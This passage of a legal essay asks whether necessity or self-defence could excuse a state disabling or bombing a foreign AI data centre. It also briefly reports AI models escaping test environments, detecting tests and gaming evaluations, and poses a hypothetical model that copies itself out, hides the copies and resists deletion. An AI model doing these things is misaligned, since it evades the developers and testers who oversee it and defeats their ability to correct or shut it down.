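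Ago wavered on this question. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980) reports that on 24 June he told his colleagues they had agreed necessity could "in no event justify recourse to armed force". Later in the same speech he said it would be going too far to exclude the plea in every case short of aggression, because a state could then not enter its neighbour's territory to fight a fire that threatened its own. Manton thinks Ago appeared to give up his distinction in the earlier remark, but the later one suggests he had not. The fire is a poor example of force, though, because firefighters who cross a border infringe the neighbour's sovereignty without attacking anyone.

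### How the argument has fared since

Governments were firmer than Ago when they discussed the draft in the General Assembly's legal committee in November 1980. No state argued that necessity could excuse the use of force, and Manton counts eight that opposed any such plea, including India, Italy and Chile. The Netherlands and Mexico argued that force would always seriously harm an essential interest of the target state, so the plea could never meet its own conditions. Romania, Tunisia and Egypt thought the Charter implicitly excluded the plea.

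When Yugoslavia sued Belgium over NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, Belgium pleaded necessity as one of its defences before the International Court of Justice. The Court found in 2004 that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the argument.

Some writers still defend necessity as a plea for limited force, usually to rescue nationals, stop atrocities or attack terrorists abroad. Kajtár (2021), in *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations*, notes that lawyers often make the argument about terrorist groups, because the state in which a group is based may not be responsible for its attacks. Similarly, a state might not be responsible for the actions of a company training a dangerous AI on its territory.

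There is a reasonable policy case for keeping the ban on force strict and excusing the rare state that breaks it for a very good reason. Vidmar, in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, illustrates it with a speed limit. Drivers may respect a strict limit more if courts consider their excuses case by case than if the limit itself contains exceptions. But the analogy relies on courts to judge the excuses, and most states that use force never have to explain themselves to one.

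Manton objects that a plea of necessity would undermine all three lawful grounds for force. A state could use force without Security Council authorisation, consent or an armed attack, the limits on which the Charter system depends. A government with too little evidence for self-defence would plead necessity instead.

He also relies on the International Court of Justice's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 people, and the Royal Navy then swept the area without Albania's permission. Britain argued that it had urgently needed to secure the mines as evidence. The Court rejected this supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force". Britain had not attacked Albania, so the sweep was about as minor as a forcible act could be. Britain's defence resembled the modern plea of necessity but was not quite the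 same.

Ago's distinction still has some support in the International Law Commission's texts. The Commission's 2001 list of clearly recognised peremptory norms included the ban on aggression but not the ban on all force. The annex to its later conclusions on peremptory norms kept that wording (International Law Commission, 2022). Manton replies that many states, the International Court of Justice and most writers regard the whole ban on force as peremptory. Even James Green, a British lawyer who questions that view, accepts that an overwhelming majority of scholars hold it.

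Even if Ago was right, the plea would probably fail for a strike on a data centre. If no peremptory norm prohibits minor force, Article 26 does not block the plea, but paragraph 21 and the Charter's short list of exceptions still do. A strike on a data centre is also not minor. Bombardment counts as aggression under the General Assembly's definition, which adds that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression.

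### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

In one famous case, a government bombed foreign property to prevent a disaster, and nobody complained. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying 119,000 tons of crude oil, ran onto submerged rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Nearly 30,000 tons leaked within two days. The British government tried detergents, which had little effect, and then supported a salvage company that hoped to refloat the ship. On 26 and 27 March the tanker broke into three pieces and another 30,000 tons escaped. The salvage company gave up, and the next day the government began bombing the wreck, which burned nearly all the remaining oil.

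Britain offered no legal justification for the bombing, but it stressed the extreme danger and said it had bombed the ship only after everything else had failed. In its 1980 report to the United Nations, the Commission concluded that necessity would have made the bombing lawful even if the ship's owner had tried to prevent it. After the bombing, states adopted a treaty letting coastal states intervene on the high seas against ships that threaten them with serious oil pollution.

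The case is useful to a government that wants to stop dangerous AI training because nobody had intended the spill, and neither Liberia nor the owner had attacked Britain. It also suggests that a state can plead necessity for destroying something, not just for failing to do what it promised, and that using military aircraft does not by itself defeat the plea.

But the *Torrey Canyon* was a wreck on the high seas, outside Liberian territory. By bombing it, Britain may have breached its obligation to leave a foreign ship there to the authority of the state that had registered it, but hardly anyone would call that a use of force against Liberia. The owner seemed to have abandoned the ship, and Liberia had little to lose. As Ago told the International Law Commission, nobody had needed to ask whether Britain's interest in a clean coast outweighed Liberia's interest in the wreck. A working data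 centre is on the target state's own territory, probably has people inside, and may be among the most valuable buildings in the country.

The lack of protest is also ambiguous, because other governments may have accepted that necessity excused the bombing or may have seen no breach worth complaining about. Sir Francis Vallat, a British member of the Commission, thought a state in Britain's position might have had two separate legal grounds. The case is good evidence that states tolerate drastic action against an environmental emergency when no other state suffers much from it, but very weak evidence that they would excuse an attack on another state's territory.

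### When is a cyber operation a use of force?

If necessity cannot excuse force, the acting state has to know how much it can do to a data centre before its action counts as force. There is rarely any doubt that bombing counts. Most governments and lawyers decide whether a cyber operation counts by looking at its consequences. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, which an international group of experts published in 2017 as a restatement of existing law, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

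The experts listed eight factors that governments would probably consider when deciding whether an operation is a use of force. Severity matters most, and an operation that injures people or does more than trivial damage to property qualifies on that ground alone. The other seven are how quickly the effects appear, how directly the operation causes them, how far it intrudes into the target's systems, how easily the effects can be measured, whether the operation is military, how closely a state is involved, and whether international law generally permits that kind of act. Espionage and economic pressure, for example, are less likely to count as force because no general rule forbids them.

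Governments differ most over whether cyber operations that do no physical damage count as force. In 2012 Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, compared the damage from a cyber operation with the damage from a bomb or missile. France also considers the origin of the operation, the extent of the intrusion and the nature of the target. The Netherlands does not rule out that very serious financial or economic effects could make an operation a use of force.

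Suppose the acting state stops the chips in a data centre with a signal and can restart them with another. Under Koh's comparison, that is well short of force. If the signal instead disables the cooling until thousands of chips burn out, the acting state has used force. It is harder to classify a signal that erases the chips' built-in software, so that they look undamaged but will never run again. A target state that had to replace all its chips would surely say that the acting state had destroyed them. The Tallinn experts accepted, in discussing sovereignty, that loss of function can sometimes be as serious as physical damage, but they could not agree on a threshold.

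The data centre may also host a hospital's records or help run an electricity grid. Shutting it down could then kill people even if it damaged no machines. If people died, the acting state would find it hard to deny that it had used force, particularly if it could have foreseen the deaths.

### Which states accept necessity in cyberspace?

Below that threshold, necessity is available in principle. Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual restates the main conditions of Article 25 and applies them to any peril, "whether cyber in nature or not". The manual's experts disagreed about whether the response could include force, and left the question open. Schaller argues in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (*Texas Law Review*, 2017) that it cannot, because of Article 26.

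Several governments have since accepted that states can plead necessity for cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes eight of them: France and the Netherlands (2019), Germany, Japan, Norway and Switzerland (2021), Sweden (2022) and the Czech Republic (2024). The list does not include the United States or China, the two states most of the strategists have in mind.

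The eight governments describe the plea of necessity differently. Japan mostly refers to Article 25, and Sweden warns that the plea will rarely succeed. France states that measures it takes out of necessity "remain peaceful", which seems to exclude force. The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. It does not require physical damage, and suggests that the loss of virtually the whole internet could be serious enough. The Czech Republic agrees that the damage need not be physical, and says a state may act before it has worked out how much damage to expect.

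Norway gives the example closest to remote disabling. It argues that if someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, the victim may under certain conditions disrupt or destroy that operation, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty.

Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, illustrates this with a fictional case. Malware is driving up the pressure in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which will probably burst within hours. Security specialists trace the malware to a server near Moscow but cannot find out who owns it. They could destroy the server with malware of their own. Lahmann argues that Norway could plead necessity without proving that Russia was behind the attack or had failed in a duty to prevent it. He treats the destruction of the server as an infringement of Russian sovereignty, not as a use of force. That is reasonable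 for one server but would be much less so for a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

The acting state would be in a similar position if it feared an AI project that nobody intended as a weapon. But the published positions are mostly about hostile cyber operations. In Lahmann's example, someone has already attacked the pipeline, whereas a company that trains an AI is normally acting lawfully in its own country. This difference does not rule out a plea of necessity, because Norway and the Tallinn experts allow for perils unrelated to computers. However, no government on the list has publicly applied necessity to anything like AI training.

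### Schaller's objections

Schaller worries that necessity is especially easy to abuse in cyberspace. A state can invoke it against a country that has done nothing wrong, incidents develop in minutes, and nobody may know at first who is responsible. A government under pressure might therefore shut down foreign infrastructure on a weak pretext and provoke retaliation. Because networks are interconnected, the shutdown might also harm countries that had no part in the dispute.

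He criticises the Tallinn Manual's experts for wording Rule 26 as a permission, unlike Article 25, and for leaving two of Article 25's conditions to the commentary. These conditions concern harm to other states' essential interests and the acting state's own contribution to the emergency. They still apply, but an official who reads only the rule will miss them.

Schaller also doubts that customary law requires a state to weigh its interests against those of others. He finds little sign of such weighing in the older disputes, and fears that the uncertainty makes it easier for governments to ignore the harm they do. There is less reason for this doubt now than in 2017, because France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have since accepted that an act of necessity must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. But a published position shows only what a government thinks the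 law is, not how it behaves. Schaller knew of no state that had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident, and none of the eight positions reports such a case.

He would like states to agree on procedures for such emergencies. Procedures would be at least as useful for AI, because a target state whose chips suddenly stop working will not know whether the acting state is preventing an accident or preparing an attack.

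### Strikes, sabotage and shutdowns

A government that bombs a data centre should not expect necessity to excuse the attack. Even if the danger was real and the attack killed few people, the government would need a valid claim of self-defence, the target state's consent or the Security Council's authorisation.

Whether necessity can excuse sabotage depends on the damage. An operation that wrecks machinery on the scale of Stuxnet is a use of force, and necessity is no more likely to excuse it than to excuse a strike. A government that broke a single server or cut one cable could argue that it had infringed the target state's sovereignty without using force, and plead necessity for that lesser breach. If a court called the damage minor force, Ago's view would help the government, but few states would accept that view today.

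Necessity can clearly cover remote disabling, and sabotage that spoils only the training run, as long as the effects fall short of force. A shutdown that the acting state can reverse is the easiest to defend. The Dutch government describes necessity as a temporary suspension of a state's obligations, and a state that has only switched off the chips can switch them back on when the danger has passed.

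## Could the danger from an AI training run meet the conditions of necessity?

Suppose a company in the target state is training a system that the acting state believes could escape human control, and the acting state sends a signal that stops the chips without damaging them. Necessity is more likely to excuse this than a more violent act, but the acting state would still have to satisfy every condition in Article 25. It could easily show that an essential interest was at stake. The International Court of Justice has accepted the ecology of a river plain as an essential interest, so it would be very unlikely to reject the survival of a country's population.

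Showing that the peril was grave would take a little more care, because "loss of control" covers a wide range of outcomes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such events, uses a definition under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It allows that even irreversible cases would vary in severity and would not always end in extinction. A system that copied itself onto thousands of rented servers might meet the definition without threatening anyone's survival. The acting state should therefore name the harm it expects, such as mass death. The dispute would then be about how likely that harm was and whether anyone could prove it.

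### What did experts say about the danger in 2026?

A target state would probably begin its defence by citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts published in February. The report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The acting state could answer with the report's finding that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a developer might release a system without having detected a dangerous capability.

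More evidence had appeared by the summer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers recent studies of AI systems that undermine human control. Researchers can now look for warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, resist a shutdown or improve the software around it. They also study how often and why systems use these abilities, since a system that can resist a shutdown may never try.

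Some systems had already got out of their test environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test that was supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic, Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

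The year's best-known estimate of the risk came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act in line with human goals) at Anthropic. In September his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's reply that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but worried about later systems that could improve themselves, and he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

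Forecasts of when such systems might arrive also changed sharply. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

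Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the probability of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

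### Can a state establish a one-in-ten chance?

If a distant peril must be "certain and inevitable", as the International Court of Justice wrote in the Hungarian case, the acting state's plea of necessity fails. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is only a lower bound, but a 10 per cent chance means that the catastrophe will probably not happen within the decade. No serious forecaster has called it inevitable, and most of those who fear it are campaigning for measures they think would prevent it.

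The acting state would do better to argue that it must prove a risk, not a future event. The Court accepted that a peril is a risk of damage. Someone forced to fire a ten-chamber revolver holding one bullet at his own head is in peril, even though he will probably survive. Paragraph 16 of the International Law Commission's commentary partly supports this argument, because it allows some uncertainty about a peril if the available evidence clearly establishes it. On this reading, a state could plead necessity over a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it could clearly establish that the chance was 10 per cent.

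That would be difficult, because nobody has calculated the probability. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3 per cent. Astronomers had calculated that figure from observations of the asteroid's orbit, others could check it, and within days new observations had reduced it to almost nothing. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. He is well placed to make one, and he had no obvious commercial reason to tell the public that his industry might kill everyone, but another expert with the same information could reasonably say 1 per cent or 50.

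His estimate also covers all AI development over ten years, whereas the acting state has to justify stopping one training run. Suppose developers carry out 50 of the most advanced runs in that decade, each with the same independent probability *p* of causing extinction. An overall risk of 10 per cent then means that 1 − (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.1, so *p* is about 0.2 per cent, or one in 475. The number 50 is arbitrary, and the later and more capable runs would surely carry most of the danger. But the acting state would need evidence that it had picked one of those runs, which a general estimate cannot provide.

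The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues have a similar weakness as evidence. They mainly predict what AI systems will be able to do, and a system that outperforms human researchers would not necessarily kill anyone. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align such a system, but a court would require separate proof of that. It would also notice how much the forecasts had changed since August. The acting state would say they changed because the evidence became more alarming, while the target state would say that nobody should disable a foreign industry based on numbers that change so much in three months. Both would have a point, but Hungary lost its case when the danger was less uncertain than this.

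The International Law Commission also excludes a peril that is merely "contingent", meaning one that depends on something that may or may not happen. A training run is dangerous only if the system becomes capable enough, the developer's safeguards fail and the system gains the means to do harm. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people could lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. If the danger will arise only on release, the target state can argue that the peril is contingent because nobody has yet decided to release the system. The judges reasoned similarly about the unsettled rules for running the Danube dams.

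Evidence about the particular run would be much stronger. Suppose the acting state obtains the developer's internal test results. They show that an early version of the system copied itself out of its test environment twice, hid the copies and resisted deletion, and that the company has since increased the computing power tenfold without fixing the fault. The acting state could then point to observed behaviour and a known cause. It still could not call mass death certain, but it would have the kind of evidence that paragraph 16 seems to require, and general optimism about AI would be a poor reply from the target state.

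Such evidence may not exist even when the danger is real. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the results will look reassuring until the developer releases it. A state that has to wait for clear proof may therefore get it only when it is too late to act. Hungary's scientists faced a similar problem with the dams. The Court held the lack of proof against Hungary, and it would probably do the same to a state that stopped an AI training run.

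### Do enormous stakes lower the required probability?

Such a strict demand for certainty is hard to accept when the possible harm is human extinction. A one-in-475 chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to about 17 million expected deaths. No government would tolerate a factory that carried a comparable risk, and a government that waited for certainty of an explosion before acting would be negligent.

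The best legal support for this argument is the precautionary principle, under which a government need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting. The idea was used before it had this name, for example by the Russian foreign minister, whom the International Law Commission quotes on the "essentially precautionary character" of the 1893 sealing ban.

Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, finds that the principle has also gained influence on international law in the 25 years after the Court ignored it in the Hungarian case, although lawyers still disagree about exactly what it requires, especially outside the European Union. He suggests that the Court might have reached a different conclusion if states had fully accepted the principle and related environmental rules by 1997. Nagy acknowledges that he was one of Hungary's lawyers in the case, so he could be expected to take this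 view.

The later history of the Danube gives some support to both sides. Hungary was right to worry about the plain's ecology. Nagy cites a 2017 study that found rare floodplain forests had slowly degraded over 23 years of operation at Gabčíkovo, although under a different scheme from the one Hungary had refused to complete. But the threat Hungary feared to the groundwater lessened, because the river became much cleaner after socialist heavy industry collapsed and European Union standards arrived.

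Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI because the potential harm is so large. They accept that scientists do not agree on the probability of extinction, but say it is generally agreed not to be zero. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. In their view, this principle and the right to life together oblige governments to regulate AI before anyone has proved that it will kill people.

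If they are right, a state is not allowed to refuse to regulate AI just because the danger is uncertain, but that does not mean another state may intervene. The precautionary principle is mainly a rule against governments delaying their own protective measures, and it has never been a general permission to break obligations to other countries. Human rights treaties also mostly protect people within a state's own territory or control, so it is unclear whether a government owes a foreign population a duty to regulate its AI companies.

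Druzin and colleagues might help the acting state more by showing that the target state had broken the law. Countermeasures seemed unavailable earlier because no general rule forbids a state to allow the training of a powerful AI. If states owe one another a duty to regulate, a target state that ignores it commits a breach, and an injured state could respond with countermeasures short of force. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, makes a similar but more cautious claim, that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow the development of AI agents on their territory. A government that disabled a foreign data centre on such an uncertain legal basis would be taking a large risk.

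There is also a reason to require more than high stakes. If a tiny probability were enough whenever someone feared extinction, a state could justify disabling its neighbour's virus laboratory or particle accelerator by describing a terrible enough accident. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. The court held that, however great the feared damage, she still had to show a conceivable connection between it and the experiments. People who fear AI have a better case than she did, since some of the people who build it share their fear, but they still need evidence for each step between a training run and a catastrophe.

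A target state could invoke precaution too. Disabling a training run remotely might provoke retaliation against the acting state's networks and eventually, though the chance is small, a war between nuclear powers. It might also interrupt work on medicines that would have saved many lives. A government that cites unlikely disasters to justify a shutdown also has to count the unlikely disasters that the shutdown could cause.

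The most sensible rule would let a state show a lower probability when the peril is graver, but would not let it rely on weaker evidence for that probability. A well-documented 10 per cent chance of mass death from a particular run would be enough, while a guess of 10 per cent about AI in general would not. A tribunal could adopt this rule without rewriting Article 25, because paragraph 16 requires a clearly established peril but sets no percentage. But no tribunal has done so, and a government that relied on the rule today would be asking a court to go further than the Hungarian judgment.

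### Would a shutdown be the only way?

Even if the acting state proved the peril, it would still have to show that no lawful means could have averted it. If the developer rents its computing power from a cloud company in the acting state, for example, that company may be able to suspend the service under its contract. The acting state could also show its evidence to the target government, which may know less about the run than a foreign intelligence agency does. That government would have a strong reason to listen, because its own population would be in danger.

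The acting state could also ask the developer to stop, and recent events suggest that the developer might agree. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites Ars Technica, Anthropic later delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. OpenAI then joined the call for a slower pace but did not commit to specific measures. A court would want to know whether the acting state had requested at least a short pause, such as two weeks, before it acted.

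Sanctions and export controls are lawful unless the acting state has promised not to use them, but they usually work too slowly. A developer that already has its chips can finish a run of a few months before a ban on new ones affects it. The acting state could argue that sanctions were not a real option for stopping this run, but that argument would be weaker if the state had known about the project for a year and done nothing.

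The Security Council could act faster. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can order states to interrupt economic relations and communications with a country. China or the United States would veto an order against itself, so a state acting against either could reasonably say that asking was pointless. But if the data centre were in a smaller country that no permanent member would protect, a referral would be a real alternative, and skipping it would badly weaken the plea of necessity.

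States might also agree on limits. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, contend that technology leaders' warnings about AI warrant urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a target state could argue that the acting state should have proposed inspections before it moved to stop the training.

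The prospects for an international agreement are mixed. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe progress in the United Nations' forum on AI but growing distance between the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines what the two governments might accept if both wanted warning of each other's progress. They would declare training runs above a certain size in advance, and their laboratories and data centres would keep records that were hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

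Daley doubts that better technology alone would make such a deal work. Inspections that reassure one side also reveal the other's secrets, and methods of hiding those secrets leave more doubt about compliance. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

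Daley's agreement would also let declared training continue, so it would not by itself remove the danger. But it would change the legal position, because the acting state would have records of the run instead of guesses, and a secretariat where it could raise concerns. If it used those records to show that a run was dangerous and the target state then refused to discuss them, the acting state's claim that it had no other option would be much stronger.

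For now, a court would have to decide how much weight to give negotiations that have barely begun. The International Court of Justice counted ongoing talks against Hungary, but Hungary had years before the dams would cause most of the damage it feared. A state that discovers a dangerous run two weeks before completion has much less time. But a government that has read the forecasts for 2027 and turned down every invitation to negotiate should not expect a court to consider only those two weeks.

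The shutdown also has to protect the interest used to justify it. If the developer can move the work to another data centre within a month, or if three other companies are close behind, stopping one set of chips may achieve very little. The acting state can answer that a month would give it time to persuade the target government or bring the matter to the Security Council. That is a fair argument for a short shutdown with a definite purpose, but a less convincing one for a shutdown that continues for a year while nobody negotiates.

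### Who else depends on the chips?

The acting state must also not seriously impair other states' essential interests. Remotely disabling a data centre could do so even without physical damage, because the chips that train an AI system can also run finished ones for millions of users. A single data centre might be training a new model while its other chips help hospitals to read scans or banks to detect fraud. According to the article in Just Security, international law protects AI agents that public or private bodies use for inherently governmental functions, including health care, transport and financial services.

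The harm from stopping a training run would depend largely on how precisely the acting state could target the chips. If it can stop the chips assigned to the run without affecting others, it will harm the developer and hardly anyone else. If its signal reaches every chip of the same type, it may disrupt public services in countries uninvolved in the dispute. Each of those countries could claim a breach of its own rights, and the acting state would have to justify its conduct towards each of them.

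Read literally, the article would rule out a shutdown that seriously damaged another country's health system, even if the shutdown saved everyone on Earth. The International Law Commission's commentary is less strict and treats the condition as a comparison of interests. Human survival would easily outweigh the damage to the health system if the peril were certain. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in 475 and the disruption to hospitals is nearly certain, the result depends on whether a court is willing to multiply the probability of each harm by the number of deaths it would cause.

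The target state would have essential interests of its own. It might argue that the run was vital to its economy or defence, and that a state able to switch off its data centres could do so again at any time. A government considering a shutdown should take that concern seriously even if it thinks the run is dangerous. It could reduce the harm by shutting down only the training chips, announcing how long the shutdown would last, and leaving hospitals and payment systems alone. If it cannot shut down the chips without affecting those services, it should expect to have to show that the peril is much more certain.

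### Can a state in the race plead necessity at all?

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, and the states most able to disable foreign chips are likely to have helped create it. The United States and China both have companies competing to build more powerful AI. If either disabled the other's training run, the target state would point out that its opponent's companies were competing too.

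Coxon said, as Maxwell reports, that Anthropic understands the potential consequences of superintelligence but keeps racing towards it because it fears that other companies would be less responsible. Two governments can easily reason the same way. Each then develops AI faster because of the other, and each can truthfully call the other's project dangerous. It would be strange if the law let whichever government moved first to stop the other treat the danger as the other's doing.

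An acting state that pays for data centres, buys AI systems for its armed forces and speeds up permits for new power stations contributes to the danger through its own acts. This weakens the reply that its companies are private and that international law does not automatically attribute their conduct to it. The Court found that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission", so failing to regulate may count as well. Druzin and colleagues argue that every state has a duty to regulate the extinction risk from AI. If so, an acting state that left its own developers unregulated has neglected that duty too.

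A state might have contributed to the peril in less obvious ways. Lifland and colleagues warn that if American companies soon train a superhuman AI researcher, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. If a Chinese company then used the stolen method for a dangerous run, the peril would have begun in an American laboratory. The United States would answer that a theft victim does not contribute to the thief's crimes, but China could cite years of published warnings about poor security, and it is unclear which side would win.

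The supply of chips raises a similar problem. A government could most easily disable chips that its own companies designed, because it could order those companies to build in a way to switch them off. But then its companies would probably have sold the target state the hardware for the run. Selling ordinary computer chips years earlier would be a peripheral contribution to the danger, whereas approving a large sale to a developer already known to be reckless might be a substantial one. The built-in switch would at least show that the government had foreseen the risk and tried to limit it.

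Whether a state can plead necessity depends heavily on how a court defines the "situation of necessity". If it means the general race to build advanced AI, neither of the two leading countries could plead necessity, and some of their suppliers might be excluded too. If it means only the decision to continue one reckless run after clear warnings, a state that had no part in that decision might still qualify. The narrower definition is better, because under the broader one a government would lose the plea for having developed a technology that most governments want. But the tribunals in the Argentine cases mostly took the broader approach and held Argentina's earlier economic policies against it.

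A country with no advanced AI industry would have contributed least to the danger, but it would probably have no means of disabling anyone else's chips. A country that does develop advanced AI could improve its position by first stopping its own comparable training and offering to let others verify the pause. It would still have contributed to the danger, but these steps would make it harder for the target state to argue that the shutdown was an attempt to win the race, and would show that the acting state had tried something else before interfering abroad.

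## When may a state use force before it is attacked?

A government that destroys a foreign data centre will have to plead self-defence, because necessity almost certainly cannot excuse force. If the government has not yet been attacked, it must also explain why it did not wait. Lawyers have argued for nearly two centuries about when a state may act first, usually starting with the burning of an American steamer on the Niagara River in 1837.

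### The raid on the Caroline

Late that year, insurgents fighting British rule in Canada occupied Navy Island, on the British side of the river. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American ship, brought them weapons and recruits. On the night of 29 December a small party of British-Canadian militia crossed to Schlosser, in New York state, where the ship had docked. They seized it, set it on fire and let the current take it towards Niagara Falls.

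The raiders killed at least one American, Amos Durfee. Later accounts added more deaths, including that of a cabin boy known as Little Billy. Craig Forcese searched the archives at length for his history *Destroying the Caroline* (2018) but could not establish whether anyone else had died, according to a *Book Review* by the British lawyer James Green.

The United States protested, and Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that the raid had been a "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". The dispute then subsided until New York arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, who had allegedly boasted of taking part. *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that he faced charges of murder and arson. Britain formally accepted responsibility for the raid and demanded his release, arguing that a soldier is not personally liable for an act of his government. A jury acquitted him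 in October 1841.

By then Daniel Webster, the new American Secretary of State, had written the letter that made the incident famous. He told Fox in April 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The following year Lord Ashburton, a British envoy, agreed that a state could stop respecting another's territory only when faced with an overpowering necessity, and only "for the shortest possible period".

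The two governments closed the matter without agreeing whether the raid had passed the test. Forcese notes in *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of his history, that opinion at the time divided mostly along national lines. The English lawyer Robert Phillimore defended the raid in 1842 because the rebels had been firing on the frontier day and night. A late twentieth-century historian thought it had "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

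### Webster's formula, part by part

Webster first required a necessity *of self-defence*. A state may use force to stop an attack, but not to punish one that is over or to improve its position against a rival. He also put the burden of proof on the state that had used force, so Britain had to justify the raid.

The word "instant" concerns time, and lawyers have drawn from it the modern requirement that an attack be imminent. "Overwhelming" concerns the pressure on the defender. The threat must be too serious to tolerate while diplomats negotiate.

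The modern requirement of necessity in self-defence comes from the phrase "no choice of means". A state may use force only if peaceful alternatives have failed or have no reasonable prospect of success. This requirement is distinct from the plea of necessity under Article 25, though it resembles the "only way" test that Hungary failed.

Nobody now applies "no moment for deliberation" literally. Any government that launches an air raid has deliberated about it, usually for weeks, and it would be perverse for the law to favour leaders who had not. This is one reason to accept Green's (2006) conclusion in *Docking the Caroline* that the full *Caroline* formula is an extremely useful tool for understanding the customary law of self-defence, but that its exact words are not that law.

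Under the last, less often quoted part of the test, Britain had to show that the militia "did nothing unreasonable or excessive" even if they had been entitled to cross the river, because necessity also limits the act it justifies. Lawyers now call this proportionality. It compares the defender's force with what is needed to stop the attack, not with the size of the attack. If sinking one supply ship would have ended the danger, the British would not have been justified in shelling the town behind it as well, however many rebels were on Navy Island. But a state may sometimes use more force than its attacker has used so far, if nothing less would stop the attack.

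This famous test for acting before an attack comes from a case in which the attack had already begun. The rebels had invaded Canada by occupying Navy Island, which was British territory, and had shelled the Canadian shore and boats on the river. Forcese argues that lawyers today would see the raid as a response to a single armed attack still in progress. Green had thought the raid at least partly anticipatory, because the ship had docked for the night and had not started its next trip, but he found that view less credible after reading Forcese.

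Green suggests this may not matter, because later lawyers and governments adopted the formula as a test of imminence whatever the facts had been. That is fair, but it means the formula's authority depends on how states have used it since, rather than on what Britain did in 1837.

### Was it self-defence or necessity?

The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary on Article 25 that the *Caroline* case, though lawyers often cite it as self-defence, "really involved the plea of necessity". The letters give this view some support. Webster complained of hostile acts in the territory of "a Power at Peace". President Tyler told Congress in December 1841 that the United States would never let a foreign government invade its territory to deal with lawbreakers there, except in "the most urgent and extreme necessity". The United States had not attacked Canada, which also fits necessity better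 than self-defence.

There is also a good case for calling the raid self-defence, because the rebels were attacking Canada and the raiders destroyed a ship that was supplying them. Green notes that both governments repeatedly discussed whether the United States was unwilling or unable to restrain the rebels. Some states now use almost the same words to justify striking armed groups in countries that have not attacked them. Forcese finds growing evidence that customary law accepts this argument, but he warns that such a vague doctrine is easy to abuse.

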